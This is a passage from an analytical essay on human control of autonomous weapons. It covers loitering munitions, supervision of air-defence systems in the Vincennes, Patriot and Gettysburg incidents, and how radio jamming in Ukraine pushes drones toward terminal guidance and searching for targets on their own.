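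Wood accepts that the dog analogy is imperfect and offers it as a starting point. It is most useful for thinking about training and responsibility. It does less to justify sending a weapon out of sight, because dog handlers usually stay close enough to call the animal back. A handler may also work with the same dog for years, whereas a software update can quickly change every munition in a brigade.

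The most direct argument against last-minute approval comes from Michael Santoro, a management professor, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see one. They may fail to stop an attacker if they hold fire, or kill a family if they shoot. Santoro argues that no system can remove both risks, and that balancing them is a policy question that tired operators would settle differently each time. He concludes that designers and commanders should set the balance beforehand. Operators, in his view, should watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, and should not second-guess single shots.

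Critics reply that battle is too unpredictable for rules made in advance. Santoro answers that if a situation is too novel for software trained on extensive data, one person under extreme pressure is unlikely to handle it better. He limits this conclusion to operators who see only what the software sees, and for them the point is fair. The argument doesn't apply to someone with better information, such as the weapons officer who saw the church in Kosovo.

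A monitor watching for systemic failure also can't detect one until some attacks have gone wrong. Suppose the brigade launches its 60 munitions a day into areas like the smaller one, and civilian traffic there rises from ten vehicles to 50. If every munition finds something to attack, wrong attacks will rise from about three a day to 13. A monitor who reviews video of every strike would probably notice within hours and stop the launches. By then the munitions would have destroyed several more civilian vehicles, some of which might have been saved if a person had to approve each attack. The two kinds of oversight catch different mistakes, so a force that has the staff and a working link has little reason to give up either.

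### Whether approving a class of attacks is a judgment about this one

The main objection to deciding early is that the officer approves a kind of attack without judging the specific one that takes place. In Sari's legal version of this objection, the duty to verify a target has four parts: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that this is the object the weapon will hit. Before launch, an officer can establish that rocket launchers in general are military objectives, but this does not establish whether the object a sensor later detects is a launcher or a lorry. Sari argues that the duty concerns that particular object and therefore cannot end when the officer activates the munition.

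The ICRC reaches a strict result by different reasoning. In its view, each time the weapon selects and engages something is a separate attack that begins at activation. Activation is the last chance for a person to judge these attacks, so the user must be satisfied then that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time during the search. She must also allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. She probably could not meet this requirement on a road through villages, where a launcher that is alone at 14:00 may have a bus beside it at 14:08.

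Ukraine may already have seen what can happen when nobody can supervise an attack. Homeland Security News Wire reported that an AI drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. The apparent lack of an antenna is not evidence of what limits the Russian crew had set, or whether they cared about civilians at all.

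Defenders of advance limits reply that armies have long used weapons even though conditions around the target can change after launch. Trumbull makes this point about long-range weapons in general. A cruise missile flying 800 km at 800 km/h takes an hour to arrive, and a family may walk past the target in the last minute. Few people would call the missile unlawful because of that risk.

The cruise missile is a weaker precedent for the loitering munition than it first appears. Somebody has usually studied the building a cruise missile will hit, so only the surroundings are uncertain, whereas a loitering munition's target is uncertain too. A homing torpedo is closer, because after launch it can turn towards whatever ship its sonar detects, which may not be the one the crew aimed at. But a submarine crew has normally tracked a ship before firing, the torpedo runs for minutes, and there may be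 no other vessel for miles. The torpedo is therefore a good precedent for a loitering munition that has a narrow target profile and searches an almost empty area for a short time.

Landmines are a less encouraging precedent for setting limits in advance. The ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons because whoever steps on one sets it off. Governments first tried to limit their use, adopting a protocol in 1980 and adding rules in 1996 on fencing, monitoring and how long mines stay active. Most then decided that limits were not enough for mines that target people, and agreed in 1997 to ban them. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. A munition that attacks only vehicles is also easier to defend because it doesn't directly target people, although vehicles contain people.

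Some objections would remain even if the limits worked perfectly. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. Boulanin and colleagues describe one loss, the user's freedom to hold fire when the law would let her shoot. Scharre's sniper team used that freedom when it spared the girl in Afghanistan. An officer who sets limits in advance can order restraint in situations she foresees, but she can't decide to spare a particular person whom she never sees.

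Existing law may also narrow the choice between the three arrangements. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon is no excuse for skipping a feasible check that another weapon would have allowed. A commander who has a munition with a working video link would therefore find it hard to justify launching one that nobody can watch or stop, unless only the unsupervised munition could reach the launcher before it fired on the town.

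A force can also change the form of human control during a single flight. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, want designers to build in modes that require human input at particular steps of an attack, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes that a weapon pause for a fixed period before any high-stakes action and abort unless it receives authorisation. A separate device would enforce this rule, so that an enemy who fooled the targeting software could not bypass the pause. A strike near protected civilian sites would need approval, but low-stakes actions such as moving or collecting more sensor data would not.

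With such a device, the brigade could let its munition dive on its own over a closed artillery range but make it wait for an officer's approval near the farmhouse. Some launchers would drive away during the wait.

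## Supervising automatic air and missile defences

For more than 40 years, air-defence crews have been able to switch between approving each shot and supervising automatic fire. Their record is the longest test of whether people can supervise a weapon that fires by itself. It includes interceptions that no crew could have managed by hand, and accidents in which people ignored good data or trusted bad data.

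### What a crew can see and stop

Much of the public record concerns three American systems. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Patriot is a land-based battery that fires missiles at aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and tracks many objects at once. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* lists four Aegis modes, only one of which lets the ship fire without further human action.

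| System and mode | Who or what fires | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | An operator, at a target the gun has found | By not firing |
| Phalanx, automatic | The gun's computer | With a "hold fire" setting |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | The system, once an operator authorises it | By refusing, or aborting the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | The system | By halting the engagement, keeping launchers on standby, or aborting the missile in flight |
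| Aegis, manual, semi-automatic and "Auto SM" | A crew member, by a deliberate action | By not taking that action |
| Aegis, "Auto-Special" | The system, if an object meets criteria the crew has set | By overriding it |

A weapon can be in automatic mode and still be set not to fire. When the cruiser USS Vincennes fought Iranian gunboats in July 1988, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order. The other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

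The crew of an Aegis ship or a Patriot battery usually cannot see the aircraft they are deciding about, only a symbol on a screen with its course, speed and height, and an identity that the computer or a colleague has assigned. That identity depends heavily on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that prompts an aircraft's transponder to send a code. The right military code identifies a friend, but a missing reply may mean an enemy or a broken transponder.

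Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. As the US Army psychologist John Hawley explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, and the Army came to rely on it.

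### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, was then exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had recorded the radar data and many of the crew's button presses, so investigators could compare these records with what the crew believed.

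The radar detected the airliner at 10:17 local time, 87 km away. About three minutes later, the sailor responsible for identification saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14. The investigators concluded that he had left his IFF receiver set to the distance of the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

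Another crew member labelled the symbol "F-14" on the ship's large screens. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, some of them to an "Iranian fighter". The airline pilot, busy with his climb, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Even if he had been, the wording would not have made it clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

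Rogers had intended to fire at 37 km but held off. When the airliner was less than 28 km away, a crew member began reporting over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending. Twenty to thirty seconds later, Rogers decided to fire.

| | The ship's recorded data | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Civilian throughout | A military code linked to F-14s |
| Height | Climbing, to 13,500 feet when hit | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
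| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor | Off the usual centre line and moving to attack |

The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet on its way down, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

Humans were in the loop for this decision. Rogers turned a firing key, and another crew member pressed a "firing authorize" button after confirming the order aloud. Rogers relied on a senior air-warfare officer beside him, who passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without looking at the small readout on his own console, which showed it climbing. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that the man reporting the descent had unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

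Lack of time explains only part of the failure. Rogers had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and checking its height would have taken a few seconds. But he was watching the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had thrown books and equipment to the floor. The air-warfare officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters, a duty the inquiry recommended taking away from him. Two sailors on the frigate USS Sides, which was about 33 km away and not in the gun battle, recalled recognising an airliner. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship.

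Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer system. However, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large one from a small one. An automatic mode set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached from Iran and ignored warnings could therefore have killed the same passengers.

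Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had settled the matter. Both thought Rogers had acted reasonably on what he was told, and nobody faced discipline. The first public account had repeated the crew's beliefs, and it might have stood without the tapes. Crowe initially said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

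Human error only partly explains the Vincennes accident. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and the IFF receiver did not follow the aircraft unless someone moved its setting by hand. A better display would have made the officer's mistake easier to catch. Fogarty recommended looking at changes to both the screens and the receiver. *Machine Failing* (2024) treats Vincennes and the Patriot accidents of 2003 as examples of how flaws in procurement and software development contribute to military accidents.

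### Two aircraft lost to Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy battery.

The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were defending themselves. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The crew had very little other information that could have led them to doubt the classification in that time. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that the military IFF system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. It also found that data links between air-defence units were so weak that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

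After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before anything fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired once it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

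The commanders had added a human check, but it worked only if everyone remembered the position of two switches. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army had trained them to do. He also doubted that the launch crew even knew they had engaged an aircraft. His objection is persuasive, because leaders who set up a system in which "ready" means "fire" bear more responsibility than an officer who used the word in its ordinary sense.

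Such rare mistakes mattered because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The two aircraft lost amounted to only about one in 20,000 flights, but those two mistakes were 18 percent of the 11 engagements. The loitering munition searching among civilian vehicles had the same problem.

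The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But it thought the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also recommended a working IFF system and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

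#### What Hawley found

Hawley had predicted much of this in a 1992 paper warning about automation in air defence. After the accidents, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had foreseen everything that happened. But the Army had cut training and used less experienced crews after the 1991 war. Training emphasised fixed drills, so crews learned procedures without learning when to distrust the computer.

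Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are bad at this kind of work. They lose vigilance during quiet periods, and when something happens they first have to work out what the system has been doing. Training helps, but he was no longer sure what training would be adequate. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

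He does not conclude that operators should approve every shot. In a mass attack by ballistic missiles, a crew that trusts the system too little may let some through. The response to the 2003 accidents shows the danger of overcorrecting. After the second accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of use, though luckily no more missiles came.

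Hawley wants crews to accept that the system can be wrong, and to practise on difficult cases until they learn when to trust it. He also wants the military to change how it develops such systems, because its usual process settles detailed requirements at the start. The Army added checks on firing decisions and taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

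### USS Gettysburg and the war with Iran

In December 2024 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg trusted equipment that was not working, which was nearly the opposite of the Vincennes crew's mistake of disregarding correct data. Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea after a Houthi attack with drones and cruise missiles. Two Super Hornet jets were coming in to land when the cruiser fired a missile at each. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

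Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the crew came to mistake the jets for cruise missiles. Some aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown". The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF system had been failing for weeks, but the people on watch did not know it was faulty that night. They therefore could not allow for the fault, and the lack of a friendly reply looked to them like evidence of an enemy.

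Somebody could also have stopped the shooting sooner. The strike group's lawyer, one of the first people to notice a problem, saw friendly markings on a supposed missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. A stop control is useful only if a crew has practised ordering a ceasefire on incomplete information.

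Navy investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days working with the carrier group and taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

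The Navy's short summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up) as causes. It does not mention the equipment, although the IFF fault affected other ships too and The War Zone quotes a senior officer as saying that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Anyone who read only the summary would conclude that better crews would be enough to fix the problem.

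The 2026 war with Iran is a warning against the opposite assumption, that the machine must be to blame. On 2 March three American F-15Es crashed in Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. Suspicion first fell on a Patriot battery, according to Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion*, a Bosnian report. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing people familiar with the early findings, that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had misidentified the jets and fired three missiles. If that is right, a pilot's decision rather than an automatic mode led to the worst friendly-fire loss described here.

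Central Command has also said that friendly fire brought down an American F-16 near Iran on 4 December (Aviation Week, *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran*, 2026). The announcement does not establish whether an automatic system was involved. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked the Pentagon how its revised autonomy directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that an enemy provokes by deceiving hastily fielded systems.

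### Ukraine's Octopus interceptor

Ukraine has applied automatic defence to a newer threat, drones. Its Octopus interceptor is also a drone and does not need approval for each shot. The Cipher Brief compares it to the supervised defensive weapons that US policy already allows, and defends it by arguing that waiting for approvals in a mass attack could lead to more deaths.

The argument is sound in principle, but it depends on how many more drones get through while operators approve shots, and on how often automatic interceptors hit friendly aircraft. Suppose 100 drones attack a city, and one in ten of those that get through kills somebody. If waiting for approvals lets ten more drones through, one more person dies per raid. Suppose also that automatic interceptors sometimes destroy a friendly helicopter, killing the four people aboard. Automatic fire would kill more people than waiting only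 if this happened more than once every four raids. When only three drones attack, however, an operator may have time to approve every shot without letting any through, and automatic fire would then endanger the helicopter without saving anyone.

Octopus may also have an easier task than Patriot had in 2003. Where few crewed aircraft fly, a wrong interception will usually destroy one of Ukraine's own drones, which is a minor loss. But The Cipher Brief gives no count of interceptions, errors or lives saved to support its claim about casualties. With early warning, a few operators can also approve interceptions against a fairly large raid. It would make sense to switch on automatic interception when a raid exceeds what the operators can handle, after closing the area to crewed aircraft.

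The Cipher Brief's broader proposal is useful whatever the casualty figures turn out to be. Under it, forces would state, for each type of mission, what role the human has, why, and what they are giving up in speed or survival or accepting in risk of escalation. If this had been required for Patriot in 2003, someone would have had to explain why a mode suited to mass missile attacks was in use under thousands of friendly flights.

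### Whether these systems lowered the standard

International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that air defences have changed what counts as human control. On their account, militaries gave computers more of the work over several decades, and operators became supervisors with little capacity to question a particular target. Governments came to treat that reduced role as normal and acceptable. This standard emerged from how armed forces designed and used the weapons, not from a treaty conference.

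Hawley's experience supports much of this. He says US air defences had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined and that had little effect on how the military developed or used them. Officials would declare the requirement met even if it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". The order of events also fits, since Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis were in service long before the Pentagon wrote its autonomy directive in 2012, and the directive exempted supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

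The standard for human control has tightened at times as well as loosened, though. The Army first told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode, relaxed that rule after an apparent success in 1991, and tightened control again after the deaths in 2003. The Defense Science Board also called for more human control. Automation did not erode the human role on the Vincennes, where people made the decision and the computer had better information than they did.

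Without a high degree of automation, crews could not have intercepted the nine Iraqi missiles reliably, and people on the ground might have died. Those interceptions are evidence that the machine worked, but they don't show that supervision did, because its purpose is to stop the wrong shots. In 2003 it stopped neither of the two that brought down aircraft. The third Super Hornet that Gettysburg targeted but did not fire on may be a case in which someone intervened, although Air Force Times gives no reason for the crew's restraint.

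Bode and Watts are therefore more convincing about supervision than about automation. Automatic fire is easy to justify against a ballistic missile heading for a city, even if the operator can contribute little. It is much harder to justify when friendly or civilian aircraft are in the same airspace and the operator is supposed to keep the system from firing on them. A government that cites Patriot as a model for other weapons should be able to say how often its operators have stopped a mistaken engagement. Neither the board's public summary nor Hawley gives that number.

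## Keeping control of a weapon when its radio link is jammed

Crews of Patriot batteries and Aegis ships often lack time or good information, but they usually have a working connection to their weapons. Drone pilots in Ukraine tend to have more time and better information, but a less reliable connection. A pilot may follow a lorry for several minutes before deciding to attack it, then lose both the video feed and the controls seconds before impact.

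Radio jamming is the main reason weapons are becoming autonomous. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which drown out control signals within about 200 to 300 metres. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials, US and Ukrainian manufacturers and others involved in the war for the report. If a drone approaches a lorry at 25 m/s and the lorry's jammer reaches 250 metres, the pilot loses control of the drone ten seconds before it arrives. A lorry driving at 40 km/h covers 111 metres in that time, so a drone that held its course would miss.

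Hills and buildings can also cut the link, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones. Even a working signal can arrive two or three seconds late. The pilot could still have enough time to decide, but most attack drones needed software that could finish the flight after that decision. Interceptors such as Octopus, by contrast, are automated mainly for speed.

### Who decides what in terminal guidance

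VGI-9 is one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems for terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone by hand and looks for a target in live video, with an enlarged picture in the corner of her screen. Once she recognises one, she activates the lock, and the software steers the drone into a dive at the point she selected. She can still adjust its course while the link holds, perhaps towards the thinner armour of a tank, but the drone continues its dive if the link fails.

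A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law works similarly and costs $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch, and a red square appears around the lorry. One algorithm follows the lorry, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the lorry's outline.

The person therefore decides what to attack and when, and the software works out how to get there. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack, and the software is unlikely to stop by itself. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, follows a moving object that stands out from its background without identifying what it is. It would keep diving at a vehicle even if the men inside climbed out with their hands up.

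How much this matters depends on when the pilot locks on. According to CSIS, such software recognises targets in combat from an average of about 1 km away, a distance the weapon covers in 40 seconds at 25 m/s. If the pilot locks on at that range and only the small jammer is working, she can watch for the first 30 seconds and steer away if something changes. In the last ten seconds, when she can no longer intervene, a bus travelling at 60 km/h could reach the target from about 170 metres away. If a more powerful jammer cuts the link just after she locks on, the bus could come from nearly 670 metres away. Locking on later reduces this risk, but if she waits too long, the attack will fail.

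The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 already required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which would include these drones, to ensure that the weapons would not pick new targets when they lost their radio link.

### Software that looks for its own target

Going from following an object to finding one is a small technical step. ZIR, another Ukrainian add-on about the size of a bar of soap, has software that recognises infantry, tanks and lorries, as well as minivans and civilian cars, and can lock on by itself from 1 km. CSIS reports that, with an open-source autopilot, ZIR can also carry out an uploaded mission to find and destroy targets inside a set zone without any communication, which puts the human out of the loop.

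Ukrainian investigators think Russia's V2U drone works this way. Examples they recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile-phone networks, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communications, but they had a small Nvidia computer running software that recognises objects. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

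One of her examples is weaker than the hardware evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She takes this as a sign that the drones chose their targets and coordinated by themselves. But V2Us still carried modems at that point, before the June and July recoveries, so a person might have redirected them.

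By June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) was reporting that AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevented direct control. But Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and whether a drone searches for targets on its own can depend on a setting.

### How often guided drones hit, and how many there are

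The most widely quoted hit rates come from CSIS's March 2025 study, which found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and that one or two drones could often do the work of eight or nine. These figures are estimates from interviews, not results from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some interviewees sell the equipment. No newer public comparison seems to exist.

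The improvement is smaller for highly skilled pilots. The same study reports that they typically succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so the software might roughly double their rate while multiplying a novice's by five. A "success" means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a successful strike may disable a tank without destroying it.

Hit rates measure how often drones reach the objects their pilots chose, not whether the pilots chose correctly. Suppose a pilot mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one in five of every 100 launches. At a hit rate of 15 percent, fewer than one of those five lorries is hit on average. At 75 percent, nearly four are, although the share of hits that are wrong stays the same. A brigade that buys guidance to raise its hit rate therefore has more reason to check how its pilots identify targets.

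The share of drones with guidance has grown quickly from almost nothing. In October 2024, a senior Ukrainian official said that dozens of domestic systems were in use (Hunder, 2024, *Ukraine Rolls Out Dozens of AI Systems*, Reuters). Yet Ukraine's known purchases that year included 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of nearly two million, or 0.5 percent. According to Breaking Defense, Bondar cautioned that the true number might be much higher, and she estimated that the military wanted guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025.

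There is no public information on whether Ukraine reached half. In July 2026, the journalist David Axe reported in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI terminal guidance was widespread, but he gave no percentage. He wrote that it spread to short-range quadcopters on a large scale in 2025, and in spring 2026 to fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 240 km behind the front. Bondar wrote in April 2026 that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone had basic AI functions as standard. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

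A soldier whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on rough ground. This conflicts with makers' claims, such as that VGI-9 can hit a target moving at 80 km/h. Both accounts could be right if the makers tested on open roads.

### What the drone should do after it loses the link

A commander can choose a setting for what the weapon does if it loses its radio link. The settings differ mainly in whether the weapon can still attack and, if so, who chose the target.

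| Setting after a lost link | Who chooses what it hits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch site | Nobody, as it does not attack | It brings explosives back and may lead the enemy to the crew |
| Circle and wait | The pilot, if the link comes back | The battery runs down and the enemy may shoot it down |
| Fly straight on until the link comes back | The pilot, beyond the jamming | The link may never come back |
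| Self-destruct | Nobody | The brigade loses the drone, and fragments fall on whatever is below |
| Continue to the locked target | The pilot, before the link failed | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Search for a new target | The software, within limits set before launch | It may choose a civilian vehicle, and nobody will see |

VGI-9 has a version of the third option, which its makers call cruise control. The pilot watches a signal reading on her screen and, when jamming begins to overwhelm the link, switches on a mode that holds height, speed and direction. At 25 m/s, a drone needs 20 seconds to cross a jammed area 500 metres wide. The pilot then gets her picture back and can choose a target on the far side. For drones that also lose satellite navigation, IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a system that navigates by camera. Both systems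 use autonomy to restore human control or keep the drone on course, without giving software any part in choosing the target.

Only the last option in the table, in which a drone starts searching for a target whenever it loses contact with its pilot, lets the enemy's jamming determine when a person drops out of the decision. The crew may have launched the drone expecting to approve the target, and may not have studied who else was in the area. An officer who would not have launched a searching munition into that area should not allow a drone to start searching there because it was jammed.

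If the brigade's loitering munition loses its link, a sensible default would be to let it continue only if the pilot had already locked on and impact was a few seconds away. Otherwise, it could fly on for half a minute to try to regain the link, then disarm itself over open ground. The brigade would let the munition search for targets on its own only in an area and for a period that an officer had approved.

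### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

Fibre-optic cable avoids most of these choices. The drone unwinds a thin fibre, sometimes many kilometres long, that carries the pilot's commands and the video. Jammers cannot affect this signal, so the pilot can watch until impact and turn the drone away at the last second if she sees a child. Neither radio control under jamming nor terminal guidance after a lost link allows this.

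StrategyPage's *Winning* (April 2026) reports that 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones used fibre, but gives no source for the figures. Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's decision to attach fibre to its drones and scale up production had been far more effective than AI-based targeting.

Bondar points out that the cable adds weight, which reduces the explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight. The cable can also snag or break, so the drone still needs a lost-link setting. Cable-guided drones suit attacks near the front better than attacks on convoys 100 km behind it.

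At such distances, a force can still rely on human judgment by choosing targets that do not move. Operators of Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which attacks Russian oil refineries, receive a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, with satellite images and a minute-by-minute schedule. One operator described a target more than 1,250 km away. Because a refinery stays in place, analysts can study it for days beforehand, and losing the link would matter less. The last approach is still mainly manual, however, and Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how they stay in contact with the drone. Analysts cannot study a convoy this way, which is why the pressure to let software choose is greatest for moving targets far behind the front.

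### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Claims that a weapon has killed people without an operator predate the war in Ukraine. In 2021 a UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya the year before, but nobody confirmed that it had killed anyone.

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a more direct claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian company Aero Center. At an event organised by a Ukrainian embassy, he had told journalists about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. By his account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode he called "Terminator", in which they searched part of the front and attacked what they recognised. The crew had no video and could not intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used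 ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

The evidence is one man's account of the attack and his report that piloted drones later showed "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The Ukrainian news site Glavcom reports that no video of the attack exists. Dead soldiers and wrecked lorries were common near Chasiv Yar, and it was hard to tell from a later flight which weapon had hit them. Even if the attacking drones caused all the damage, it does not account for most of the ten.

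Another reason for caution is that Kokhanovskyy makes drones and benefits if people believe they work. Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Ukrainian military officials did not answer questions about the test. The date is also a little uncertain, because Glavcom places the test two years ago but during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the large one around Bakhmut was in 2023. CSIS's study found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield, even though Bondar interviewed many of the people who might have known about them. On the other hand, the claim is technically plausible, since ZIR's makers describe much the same function. Kokhanovskyy was also admitting to something his government forbids, which he had little reason to invent if he wanted to keep its goodwill.

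The test probably took place, but it is much less certain how many people the drones killed and who they were. This uncertainty is inherent in the weapon. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. If one of the ten had attacked a wounded man or a medic, the crew would not have known, and an investigator would have had almost nothing to examine. A recorder could help only if somebody recovered it after the drone had destroyed itself.

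Kokhanovskyy said the ban had kept the technology from wider use. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment took no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved. Anthony King of the University of Exeter thinks human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical. No further attacks of this kind have been reported, but that only weakly supports King's view, since the ban explains it equally well.

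The ban may also be loosening. Officials have been discussing it with manufacturers. Mykhailo Fedorov, who has since lost his post as defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea against fuel stores and military equipment. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

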